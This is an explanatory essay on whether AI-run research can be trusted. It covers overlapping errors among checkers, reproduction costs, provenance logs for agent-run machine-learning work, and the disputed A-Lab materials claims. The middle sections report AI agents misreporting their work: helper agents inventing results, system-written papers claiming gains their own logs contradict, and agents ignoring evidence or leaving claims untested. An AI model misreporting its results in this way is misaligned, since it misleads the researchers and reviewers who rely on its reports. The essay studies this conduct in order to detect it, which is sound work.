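Adding more checkers may hardly help if some errors are undetectable by all of them, which is one way their misses could have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose that no checker can detect 53 out of 1,000 errors, and that each checker also misses a random 5 per cent of the other 947, or about 47. One checker then misses about 100 errors, two together miss about 55, and ten together still miss the 53.

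| Checkers | Missed by all, if misses are unrelated | Missed by all, if 53 errors in 1,000 are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 | Practically none | 5.3% |

A miss rate of 10 per cent is also optimistic. Teams as good as the average one in Brodeur's experiment would each miss 85 per cent of known errors, so two would both miss 72 per cent even if their misses were unrelated. It would take fifteen such teams to bring the figure below 10 per cent. Agents may now do better, but Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether agents could reproduce results, not whether they could find mistakes in the code.

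The similarity of AI models' errors is harder to establish. Claude Code failed on 22 per cent of the 54 papers and Codex on 64 per cent. If the failures were unrelated, both agents would fail on about 14 per cent of the papers. But the same failure rates are possible with any overlap from zero to 22 per cent. At 22 per cent, Codex would have failed on every paper that Claude Code failed on. A paper-by-paper list of each agent's failures would show the actual overlap and take almost no effort to produce.

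There are reasons to expect some overlap. Having the published answer within reach misled both agents, so two agents that agree with a paper may both have taken the number from it. Kohler and colleagues traced failed estimates to their causes and found that most came from incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers. If a paper does not specify which respondents were excluded, agents from every company will lack that information, and so will a careful human reader.

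This favours checkers that work in different ways over more copies of one checker. One agent could run the original code while another writes a fresh analysis without seeing it, and a person could look at where the results differ. This would probably have revealed the problem in the survey example, since the two programs would have printed different numbers. Someone would still have to judge which analysis is right, and sometimes both are reasonable.

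### Which costs fall

AI can lower the cost of reading, repairing and running code. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about US$365 to reproduce one study across ten leading economics journals, and about US$750 per article for the American Economic Association's checks. In 2024 AI did not yet save money, because the AI-led teams took twice as long as the human ones and usually failed. The published tests do not yet show how much the newer agents save. Alizadeh and colleagues do not report what their runs cost. Kohler and colleagues found that their best agent processed much more text than the others, which made it slower and more expensive.

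A cheap agent could still be useful where papers would otherwise go unchecked. It could run the code behind every paper a journal receives and send the failures to a person. It would have to report the results as "the code gives these numbers", because "verified" would suggest that somebody had also looked for errors.

AI cannot analyse data that researchers have lost, may not share or will not send. This was the larger obstacle in SCORE's sample, where three-quarters of the papers had no available data. Journals can do more about this than AI companies. The Center for Open Science reports that reproduction rates tended to be higher in journals that required authors to share data.

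AI lowers the cost of replication less than the cost of other checks. SCORE's researchers started replications for only 198 of 1,500 eligible papers, because they lacked the resources or the right people for the others. AI could help most where suitable data already exist, such as a later round of the same survey. SCORE's replications with existing data succeeded about as often as those that collected new data. But agents seem worse at this work than at re-running code. Alizadeh and colleagues describe an earlier test on 19 studies, ReplicatorBench, in which AI models extracted information from papers reasonably well but were much worse at reasoning about evidence and methods.

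A replication that recruits new participants needs more of them when the effect is smaller. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 123 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, the median in SCORE's original papers. It needs about 783 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, the median in the replications. An AI agent can do this calculation in a second, but someone still has to recruit and pay about six times as many people.

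Some studies also take a long time to repeat, whatever the budget. One of the 54 papers in Alizadeh's test reports that a summer programme for students from poor families improved their university grades for years afterwards. A replication would have to enrol new students and wait years for their grades.

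## Complete records of machine-learning research done by AI agents

Machine-learning researchers study programs that learn from data. Their experiments are also programs, so a computer can store the code, data, settings and output, and researchers rarely need to recruit anyone to repeat an experiment. If complete records and easy re-running can make AI research more reliable than human science in any empirical field, they should do so in machine learning.

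Many developers of AI research systems do not publish the records a reader needs to reproduce a run. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, developers released the code for 83 per cent of 24 such systems, but released random seeds or execution traces for only 38 per cent. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and a trace is a step-by-step log of what the system did.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

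In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, US$3,000 to spend on the model, a budget for rented processors and full access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

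One question was about "personas", stable patterns in how a language model behaves, such as a formal or cheerful manner. The agent had to find out whether researchers can separate, measure and control these patterns by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given, so the agent had to design an alarm that used the model's inner workings.

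The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People supplied logins, fixed a bug in the software around the model, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on TabPFN 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute objected that the personas agent seemed to have hand-picked its five traits. He also thought its main measure might be circular, because the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted how many of the model's words came from a list of words typical of that trait.

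Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto rejected the main conclusion about TabPFN. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public.

Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. The reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. But the objections to the papers are specific enough for other experts to check. The team repeated the TabPFN test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

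### What a re-run or a record would have shown

Kirgis and colleagues read the raw exchanges with the model and all the code the agents had saved, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Before the test, 7 of 11 collaborators had expected to find selective reporting. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. A re-run would probably have found nothing wrong, because the agents supplied code to reproduce every result.

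| Fault | Re-running the code | Reading the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Concluding from a few failures that no internal signal can work | Returns the same failures | Shows that the agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours |
| Scoring a trait with words typical of the training text | Returns the same scores | Shows where the word lists came from, but not whether the measure is sound |
| Describing the alarm behind one table in two incompatible ways | Returns the same table | Shows which alarm produced the table |

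A record could settle only the last fault outright. Nguyen could not tell whether a table came from the method described in the main text or the different one in the appendix, which someone with the record could look up.

The record helps to explain the other faults. The personas agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. When the first method gave some positive results, the agent ignored the others and stopped exploring after five hours. A reader of the finished paper would not learn this. But nobody needed the record to see that the TabPFN conclusion went too far. The agent's own AI reviewer had objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish it, and the agent responded to such criticism mainly by adding caveats.

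### What a provenance record holds

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, publishes W3C PROV, a general scheme for describing the provenance, or history, of any result. It records entities, such as a data file, a script or a number in a table; activities, such as a run of the script; and agents, the people or software responsible.

Suppose an agent writes a paper claiming that a new training method reaches 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for the old one. In simplified notation, part of the record behind the 74 might look like this:

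```
score_74        generated by    run_17
run_17          used            train.py, reviews.csv, seed 3
run_17          carried out by  coding_agent
train.py        generated by    model_call_52
model_call_52   used            prompt_52, model name, temperature 1.0
```

With a complete record, a reader who doubts a score of 74 can follow links back from the score to run 17, from there to the script, and from the script to prompt 52, which produced it. If that prompt told the model to leave out short reviews, and the paper says it used them all, the reader has found a mismatch between the paper and the record. If `reviews.csv` turns out to contain duplicates, the reader can follow the links forwards to list every result that used it.

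### Who writes the record

An agent can keep its own notebook, or the software around it can log what passes in and out. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, extending the W3C PROV standard to cover AI agents. Its software sits between the agent and the language model and saves each prompt and response, with the model's name and settings, along with the inputs and outputs of the agent's tools. The record doesn't rely on the agent to log its own work completely or honestly, but a developer has to connect each tool to the software, which doesn't record unconnected tools. The team demonstrated the system on one planned manufacturing process and did not test whether it helps reviewers find errors.

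*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that requires an agent to state each hypothesis, how it tested the hypothesis and what it concluded. On three tasks the agent recorded 10 to 20 hypotheses each and left none unresolved. A notebook like this is much easier to read than a raw log, and it shows abandoned ideas as well as successful ones. But the conclusions are the agent's own interpretation of its evidence.

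An agent can also write a plausible notebook that doesn't describe what it did. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares the reasoning that language models write out to a phone call with a fitness trainer. A client told to do ten crunches can make the right noises and claim to have done them, and the trainer can't tell whether that's true. Only a log recorded outside the agent can show whether a run took place.

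In the NeurIPS test, the main agents delegated work to helper agents, and Kirgis and colleagues found five instances of helpers inventing or misrepresenting results. The main agents had been told to double-check this work and caught all five before the final draft. If they had copied the helpers' summaries into the record without checking them, the false entries would have looked like all the others.

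### How often agents misreport or ignore their results

Other tests have found many more lapses. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks such as simulating molecules and identifying the ions in a solution. They labelled the steps in a set of traces, 619 according to Science News. In 68 per cent of the traces, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it at least once. In 53 per cent it made a claim it never tested. Only 26 per cent showed the agent revising a conclusion because a result contradicted it.

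These figures come from older models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the freely downloadable GPT-OSS-120b. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the traces, including its own. Still, labelling traces can reveal when an agent ignored its evidence but reached the right answer, which checking answers cannot.

False statements also reach finished papers. In *YouRA* (2026), human auditors checked 270 automatic warnings about machine-learning papers written by three AI systems and confirmed 203 of them, including 64 of 85 about faked results and 92 of 102 about invented methods. The paper's own system, YouRA, keeps evidence in a traceable form. Of its 30 papers, 27 rested on real data, compared with 17 of 30 for AI Scientist-v2 and 11 of 30 for MLR-Agent. But YouRA still misdescribed its evidence, and after the team allowed for mistaken warnings, its papers contained about as many false statements as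 AI Scientist-v2's.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from The AI Scientist, an early system from Sakana. One project aimed to reduce the computing resources needed to train a model. Accuracy went up, but so did the use of computing resources, and the system's paper still reported improved efficiency. In another project, the plan called for several settings, but later versions of the code effectively tested only one, and the system's paper still described the original plan. Anyone re-running the code would have got the numbers in the logs, and would have had to compare them with the paper's text to find the fault.

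### Linking each claim to its evidence

Rasheed and colleagues argue that a log of actions is not enough for this, because it lists what an agent searched for and ran without showing which item supports which sentence. They want developers to measure how many claims have linked evidence, whether that evidence supports them, whether contradictions are visible and how much effort an audit takes.

*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) describes a language called Lara, in which an author declares each claim, the evidence for it and any known objections. A program then works out whether the claim stands. In the paper's example, a new method scores 0.74 and an old one 0.71. The author claims that 0.71 is less than 0.74 and, separately, that the new method improves accuracy. To support the second claim, the author has to answer three questions, including whether the effect holds on other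 kinds of data.

If the author has no answer, the program reports a "gap". In another version, the author answers all three questions but also declares an objection, an earlier experiment in which the improvement vanished on different data. The program then reports the claim as "defeated". The arithmetic claim remains "justified" in both versions. A fourth status, "contested", covers disputes in which neither side wins.

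Distinguishing the two claims is useful because a correct comparison of scores can easily be mistaken for proof that a method is better. But the failed experiment counts against the claim only if somebody declares it as an objection, and an agent defending its claim has a reason not to declare it. He and Liu also say that the program does not check whether a measurement is accurate or whether the formal claim matches the sentence in the paper.

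*ProReviewer* (2026) shows that such links tend to break when the AI system writes its log. ProReviewer reviews papers and logs the evidence for each criticism. Two people checked 120 of its criticisms and the 172 log entries those criticisms cited. The entries supported 98.3 per cent of the criticisms, but only 87.2 per cent of the entries were faithful to the paper under review. In about one entry in eight, the system had misread a table or drawn an unsupported conclusion while writing the log. A reader who checked only the criticisms against the log would have missed nearly all of these errors.

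*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a good way to test whether such records help people find errors. Machine-learning researchers get an hour to review the same AI-written paper and code, which contain planted errors, and one group can also consult an agent that audits the work. A second, automated test keeps the auditor the same and changes only the trace, which isolates the value of the record.

Some older evidence concerns a much simpler record, a label saying that a machine wrote the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study of 28 developers, who could not reliably recognise such code on their own. When they were told a machine had written it, they checked more and repaired the code better, but found the work more demanding. The label may lose its effect where nearly all the code carries it.

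### Why a re-run can fail

Re-running an agent's saved script is usually possible, but re-running the agent is much harder. A language model normally picks each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to a different experiment. In the two hardest chemistry tasks set by Ríos-García and colleagues, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5 per cent after four to six attempts, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

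One remedy is to store the model's responses and reuse them when re-running the work. This checks every step that follows from a response, but not whether the model would give the same response again.

Turning the randomness off doesn't make the results identical either, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Python shows this with three numbers:

```
print((0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3)   # 0.6000000000000001
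print(0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3))   # 0.6
```

Processors that add thousands of numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, and rounding can then make the totals differ slightly. This is normally harmless, but if two possible next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one a language model picks, and everything after that word may change too.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it, and then nobody outside the company can repeat research that used it. A downloadable model such as GPT-OSS-120b avoids this problem because researchers can keep a copy. Companies can restrict a model without withdrawing it. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

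Cost is the hardest obstacle to overcome in re-running research. Each agent in the NeurIPS test could spend US$3,000 on the model alone, and the original authors' training runs used far more processor time than the agents did. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that an auditing agent at MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference, checked some papers by reading training logs from the authors instead of repeating the training. The paper also warns that re-runs can contain errors. Organisers of a reproduction project at another conference withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

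Reading the authors' logs takes much less computation than repeating the training, but the auditor then has to trust that the logs are complete and genuine.

### Seeing the discarded runs

The best argument for complete records is that they can expose selective reporting, which re-running cannot. Suppose the new training method in the earlier example is no better than the old one, and both average 71 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across seeds. If an agent tries 20 seeds and reports the best, that score will average about 74 per cent, and the paper will compare it with the old method's 71.

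Re-running the script with seed 3 gives 74 every time. A provenance record of run 17 alone will show nothing wrong either, since the score did come from that script, data and seed. A reader needs a record of all 20 runs to take the average and see that there was no real improvement.

Omissions are hard to detect from a paper alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to a range of AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, and real papers may contain a different mix of errors. Software can automatically keep a list of every run, so readers don't have to guess what is missing.

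The list must also cover every project, because a developer could set an agent to work on 50 questions and publish the full record of only the one that went well. OpenAI similarly published its model's proofs without listing the problems the model had failed to solve. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about testing AI systems through conference reviews, where a developer can submit many papers and mention only those accepted. For AI Scientist-v2, the number of submissions was public. Three manuscripts went to a workshop, and one scored high enough to be accepted.

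### What a tamper-proof log establishes

A developer who can edit the log can delete bad runs from it. Tamper-proof logs guard against this by giving each entry a fingerprint, a number that a program calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

In a toy version, the program multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new score and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from 0, three runs that score 70, 74 and 69 produce the fingerprints 70, 79 and 40. The developer sends the last one, 40, to a journal. If somebody later deletes the first run, the remaining two produce 74 and 5, and the journal can see that the log has changed because 5 doesn't match 40. Anyone could find other scores that give a final fingerprint of 40 here, but real systems use functions for which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

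The journal's editors then know that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since the journal received the fingerprint. They do not know whether the entries were true when written, so an agent's false summary would stay in the log. They also do not know whether the developer ran other experiments outside the log, or rewrote the whole log before sending the fingerprint. Sending a fingerprint every day makes rewriting harder. Having a computing provider keep the log would make hidden runs harder, though a developer could still use a different provider.

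Fingerprints can also identify files. A Lara verdict includes a fingerprint for the research files it refers to, so readers can confirm they are checking the same version.

### Who reads the log

An agent may take thousands of steps, and its log may run to millions of lines. At two seconds a line, one person would need about 14 working weeks to read a million lines. For the NeurIPS test, seven people besides the core team worked on the logs, with help from AI, though they were studying only a handful of runs. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that people reading logs may be more likely to notice the failures they expect.

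*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises analysts to choose a question before they start, such as whether a test worked as intended. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that the log should also cover the grader, including its instructions and decision, because the grader may be at fault.

AI will have to do most of the reading, and it may be better suited to this than to other parts of reviewing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from Nature family journals, and several praised the AI reviewers for finding inconsistencies in the code. One thought the human reviewers were very good and said the AI did better only at checking the code. But AI readers can share blind spots, as repeated checks of social-science papers might. Their conclusions can also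 be inconsistent. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* reports that one auditing system's conclusions varied when it re-examined the same material.

Ordinary software can do some of the checking more reliably, such as confirming that every number in a paper appears in the output of a logged run and counting how many runs the agent made before the one it reported.

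A person can then pick ten claims at random and trace each one to its source. If a fifth of the paper's claims are faulty, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will be faulty. If one claim in 50 is faulty, the chance is 18 per cent. This check would catch a careless agent quickly but would often miss a single false result in an otherwise sound paper. It would not have caught the main fault in the TabPFN paper, because each failed signal would have led back to a real experiment.

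## Robot laboratories and the physical record

A log of a chemistry or biology experiment, unlike a log of a machine learning experiment, can store only the instructions and instrument readings, because the experiment takes place in a flask or furnace. One robot kept such a log long before language models could write code.

### Adam's yeast experiments

Ross King's group built a robot scientist called Adam and described its results in 2009. Adam studied baker's yeast. Biochemists knew that yeast cells carry out certain chemical reactions, but for some of these nobody knew which gene makes the enzyme that drives the reaction. Adam's software proposed a gene, and its robots tested the idea by growing yeast that lacked it. The reasoning ran roughly like this:

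1. Gene G makes enzyme E.
2. So yeast without gene G should make little or none of E.
3. So adding a nutrient linked to E's reaction should change that yeast's growth differently from ordinary yeast's.

Adam's software stored the hypotheses, experiments and conclusions in a formal logical language and linked them to about 6.6 million growth measurements. A reader could trace a conclusion back to the growth curves behind it. *Autonomous Research Agents* credits Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own, and describes Adam's claims as auditable by design.

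King's group also purified the proteins for three of the genes by hand and confirmed that the proteins drove the predicted reaction. This was a better check than having Adam repeat its own experiments, because yeast can grow slowly for many reasons. A fault in Adam's incubator, for example, would have affected every repeat but not a test of the purified proteins on a laboratory bench.

### How the A-Lab chose and made its materials

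The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders, such as oxides and phosphates. Robots do most of the handling, and software plans the recipes, identifies the products and decides what to try next. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of compounds with calculated stabilities, including many that nobody has reported making. The team kept compounds that were calculated to be stable or nearly so and were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard catalogue of known crystals. It left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and any composition that appeared in a set of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Of the remaining 432 compounds, 146 looked stable in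 air, and the team picked those whose ingredients it could easily get. The original paper had 58 targets and the corrected version has 57.

For each target, a model trained on published recipes looked for similar known compounds and proposed up to five sets of ingredients. Another model chose the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray machine. If less than half of the product was the target, a third program used the results to propose different ingredients. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in all, and 30 per cent produced their target.

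Chemistry World (2024) reported that the team originally claimed the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds, a success rate of 71 per cent. People then made two more by regrinding and reheating some of the failed samples by hand.

### How X-rays identify a powder

A crystal consists of layers of atoms stacked at regular distances. When X-rays hit it, each layer reflects some of them. Reflections from neighbouring layers reinforce one another only at an angle θ for which

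2d sin θ = λ,

where d is the distance between layers and λ is the wavelength of the X-rays. The instrument records a peak at each such angle, and by convention it lists the peak at 2θ. The positions and heights of the peaks form a pattern that helps to identify the crystal.

One of the A-Lab's targets was an oxide of magnesium and nickel, Mg₃NiO₄. It consists of cubes 4.203 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) wide, with metal atoms at the corners and in the middle of each face. The structure predicted in the database was ordered, with nickel only at the corners and magnesium only on the faces. In a disordered version, the two metals are scattered randomly over all these positions.

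X-ray diffraction can distinguish the two versions. For copper X-rays, with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, layers 4.203 ångströms apart should give a peak at about 21.1 degrees. But another layer of metal atoms lies halfway between them, and at this angle its reflection is out of phase with theirs. In the disordered version, every layer has the same average mixture of metals, so the reflections cancel completely and no peak appears. In the ordered version, layers that are half nickel alternate with layers that are all magnesium. Nickel atoms have more electrons and reflect X-rays more strongly, so the cancellation is incomplete and a peak remains.

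In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for this peak in the A-Lab's published pattern and found none. They also estimated the composition from the width of the cubes. Pure magnesium oxide has cubes 4.214 ångströms wide and pure nickel oxide 4.172. The A-Lab's value, 4.203, lies about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, so about a quarter of the metal atoms were nickel, as the recipe intended. The sample therefore contained the right elements in the right proportions, but it was a disordered mixture of a kind chemists had studied for years.

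### How the automatic analysis went wrong

The A-Lab's powders often contained several compounds, whose diffraction patterns overlapped. A neural network first predicted which compounds were most likely present. Software then carried out a Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed mixture would produce and adjusts the mixture until that pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

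A numerical score for the match can hide an important mistake. Suppose a pattern has 100 points and the score is the sum of the squared differences. A model that is 1 unit too high at every point scores 100, and so does a model that is perfect except that it misses one peak 10 units high. The first fault may be a harmless background error, but the second could mean that the powder contains a compound nobody has accounted for. Leeman and colleagues argue that no such score can establish that a model is even roughly right.

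The search also focused on the target compound. Leeman and colleagues object that a good fit to a new compound is not enough, because known compounds might fit as well or better. For a barium, zirconium and tin oxide, the published fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with two known compounds and leftovers of two ingredients.

They examined all 43 claimed compounds, including seven that made up less than half of their samples. They found at least one of these faults in 35 of the other 36.

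| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern matches the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis is not the one the database predicted | 8 |
| A known disordered version exists, and nothing shows that the sample was ordered | 24 |
| Other researchers had already reported the compound | 3 |

Five of the claimed compounds were lead and antimony oxides, and chemists had reported disordered versions of them in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had correctly made three of its targets, but that none was new because other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

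Both people and software contributed to the errors. When the automatic refinement gave a poor fit, people analysed the pattern by hand, and in some cases they replaced the predicted structure with a disordered one. People also wrote the paper, and *Nature*'s referees approved it. A related weakness was that the calculations behind the database represented every compound as perfectly ordered. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told *Chemistry World* that many of the patterns were identical because the A-Lab had made variants of the same compound, with one element partly replaced by another. The software treated each new composition as a new material. She thought the approach would work better for molecular compounds, where a change in composition usually changes the whole crystal.

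### What outsiders could check

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, pointed out problems with the paper on social media soon after it appeared in November 2023. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then joined him for the full analysis. They could do this without remaking the powders because the A-Lab's team had published its X-ray patterns and structure files.

Leeman and colleagues had to recover the X-ray patterns from published graphs. Their software could not read the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the measurements by adding the difference curve to the curve for the calculated pattern. They also lacked the X-ray machine's settings. They describe the reconstructed data as lower in quality than the original and do not claim that their own fits are definitive. With the raw numbers, they could have settled more of the close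 cases.

The record of failures was useful too. Szymanski and colleagues reported the outcome of every recipe, which human chemists rarely do, and sorted the 17 targets they could not make by likely cause. Eleven involved reactions that were too slow. They traced another failure, with a compound of ytterbium and molybdenum, to a mistake in the prediction. A poor choice in the database's calculations had made a well-known ytterbium oxide look less stable than it is.

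### The correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, answered Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023, offering more data in support of the syntheses. He said he had "no doubt" that a human could analyse the samples better, but that the team's aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

On 19 January 2026, *Nature* published a correction to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), almost 26 months after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now ends with "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The team removed one compound, an oxide of zinc, chromium and iron, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They then re-analysed the other 40 claimed successes by hand, and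 further referees reviewed this work. The team confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive because their X-ray patterns were too similar to those of known compounds.

| Source | Targets | Made, counting those that people reground | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 58 | 43 | Presented as novel |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 58 | 3 | None |
| Corrected paper, 2026 | 57 | 38 | No longer claimed |

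The critics were right about novelty. The gap between 3 and 38 is harder to judge because the two groups count differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the same composition and basic structure. Leeman and colleagues do not, because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The first rule is reasonable for testing whether robots can get the right elements into the right framework, but the second is better for testing whether the database predicts new materials, because the disordered version was often already known.

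The definition does not explain the whole gap, since half of the 36 compounds in the critics' table had very poor fits. The team partly answers this in its re-analysis, reporting that for each of the 36 targets it confirmed, it could fit the measured pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. But these fits used the original X-ray patterns, and some patterns cannot show which elements a sample contains. For example, the predicted pattern for a phosphate of calcium and nickel is almost the same as that of a known phosphate that contains nickel but no calcium. Leeman and colleagues therefore want laboratories to measure a new material's composition as well as its structure, as many chemical societies already require.

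### Repeating an experiment with robots

The hand analysis, a robustness check by members of the team that built the A-Lab, matched the laboratory's conclusions for 36 of 40 compounds, or 90 per cent. Leeman and colleagues started from the same experiments and accepted far fewer of those conclusions, so an agreement rate means little without the rule for counting a success. A replication would require repeating the syntheses with fresh powders, preferably in another laboratory with a different X-ray machine.

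Robots should make replication easier, because a recipe written as code can specify every temperature and time. Some companies and one university run cloud laboratories, where robots and technicians carry out experiments that customers submit as code. A second group could send the same file to the same facility and have the experiment repeated without learning the technique. In one case, a language model learned a facility's programming language from its documentation and used it to run chemical reactions.

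Sending it to a different facility is harder. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* reports that most instruments still come without a standard control interface, and that writing the missing software takes a lot of work. It classes workflows across institutions as only partly achieved. Laboratory systems also do not yet reliably annotate data as they produce it, so people often have to annotate it later. In July 2026 the roadmap proposed a reproducibility benchmark as a new goal for the following year. A common benchmark would let laboratories compare how closely their repeated runs agree.

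Repeating an experiment on one machine would not expose the precisely repeated errors that King warns about. If a furnace is 40 degrees cooler than its display, ten runs of the same recipe might give ten identical products, and the log would show the same wrong temperature each time. A second laboratory with an accurate furnace would get a different product, but both logs would list the same recipe, so the two groups would have to look elsewhere for the cause. Running the same code in both laboratories makes the cause easier to find because it rules out most differences in procedure.

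### Errors that no log shows

A sample can differ from its recipe even when the robot's log is correct. The A-Lab tried to make a phosphate of calcium and chromium from ingredients that included ammonium phosphate, which evaporates above 450°C unless it has already reacted with something else. This loss ruined every attempt. The log correctly recorded how much of each powder the robot had weighed, but the heated sample no longer contained those proportions. Szymanski and colleagues worked out the cause because they knew the ingredient's chemistry. Weighing each sample again after heating would help, but many recipes give off gases even when they succeed, so somebody would also have to calculate the expected weight loss.

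Other errors arise inside the instrument. If the powder sits a tenth of a millimetre too low in an X-ray machine whose detector is 150 millimetres away, the strongest peak of the magnesium and nickel oxide moves by about 0.07 degrees. Without a correction, the cubes would seem about 0.007 ångströms wider than they are. The whole difference between magnesium oxide and nickel oxide is only 0.042 ångströms, so the estimated share of nickel would fall from 26 per cent to about 10 per cent. The A-Lab's software adjusts for the height of the sample, as careful analysts do. If nobody had thought of this correction, a complete log of the measurements would have accurately recorded every wrong peak position.

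A log also cannot contain a measurement that nobody made. The A-Lab scanned each sample from 10 to 100 degrees, which took eight minutes. One of its claimed compounds contained magnesium, copper and vanadium. A known compound had the same composition, but with its magnesium and copper atoms in random places. The main difference between the two diffraction patterns is a peak at 9.3 degrees, just below the start of the scan. The stored data cannot show whether the sample had this peak, but anyone with the powder could check in minutes. Laboratories should therefore keep the samples as well as the data.

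At some large facilities, instruments now produce data too fast to store, so software decides within microseconds what to keep. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* warns that nobody can re-examine what the software discards, and recommends recording what it removed and why. But a record that the software discarded a signal as noise won't help a scientist who later suspects the signal was real.

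An early mistake can also affect which experiments the robots run next. The A-Lab keeps a database of reactions it has observed, 88 of them in this run. If a new recipe leads to the same intermediate products as an earlier one, the software can skip the rest of the test, which in some cases cuts the number of possible recipes by up to 80 per cent. But if the X-ray analysis has misidentified an intermediate product, the software may skip a recipe that would have worked, and the log will contain no failed experiment to investigate.

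### Checking the measurement

People who work with their hands sometimes notice faults that they were never told to record. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, give the example of how a pipette "feels" when something is wrong with it. They fear that young scientists who train in automated laboratories will never learn this and that experienced ones will forget it, though they don't measure how much skill people lose. Robots could replace some of this knowledge with sensors, such as one that checks the pressure inside a pipette, but only if someone knows that the pressure is worth checking.

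Some newer systems check their own work before an experiment starts. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes an AI system, built by researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, that turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a laboratory robot and corrects its own mistakes, though it still needs expert supervision. Such a check can find an instruction to put 12 millilitres into a 10-millilitre tube, but it cannot confirm that a bottle on the robot's shelf contains what its label says.

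Software can be more cautious in interpreting experimental results. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* describes an AI agent for Rietveld refinement whose scoring rules reward chemically credible fits and flag cases it can't reliably handle, whereas the A-Lab's software would have looked for the best fit. Leeman and colleagues would add an explicit comparison with known compounds, including disordered ones, before anyone claims a new material. When the X-ray patterns are too similar, a laboratory needs a different kind of measurement, such as neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

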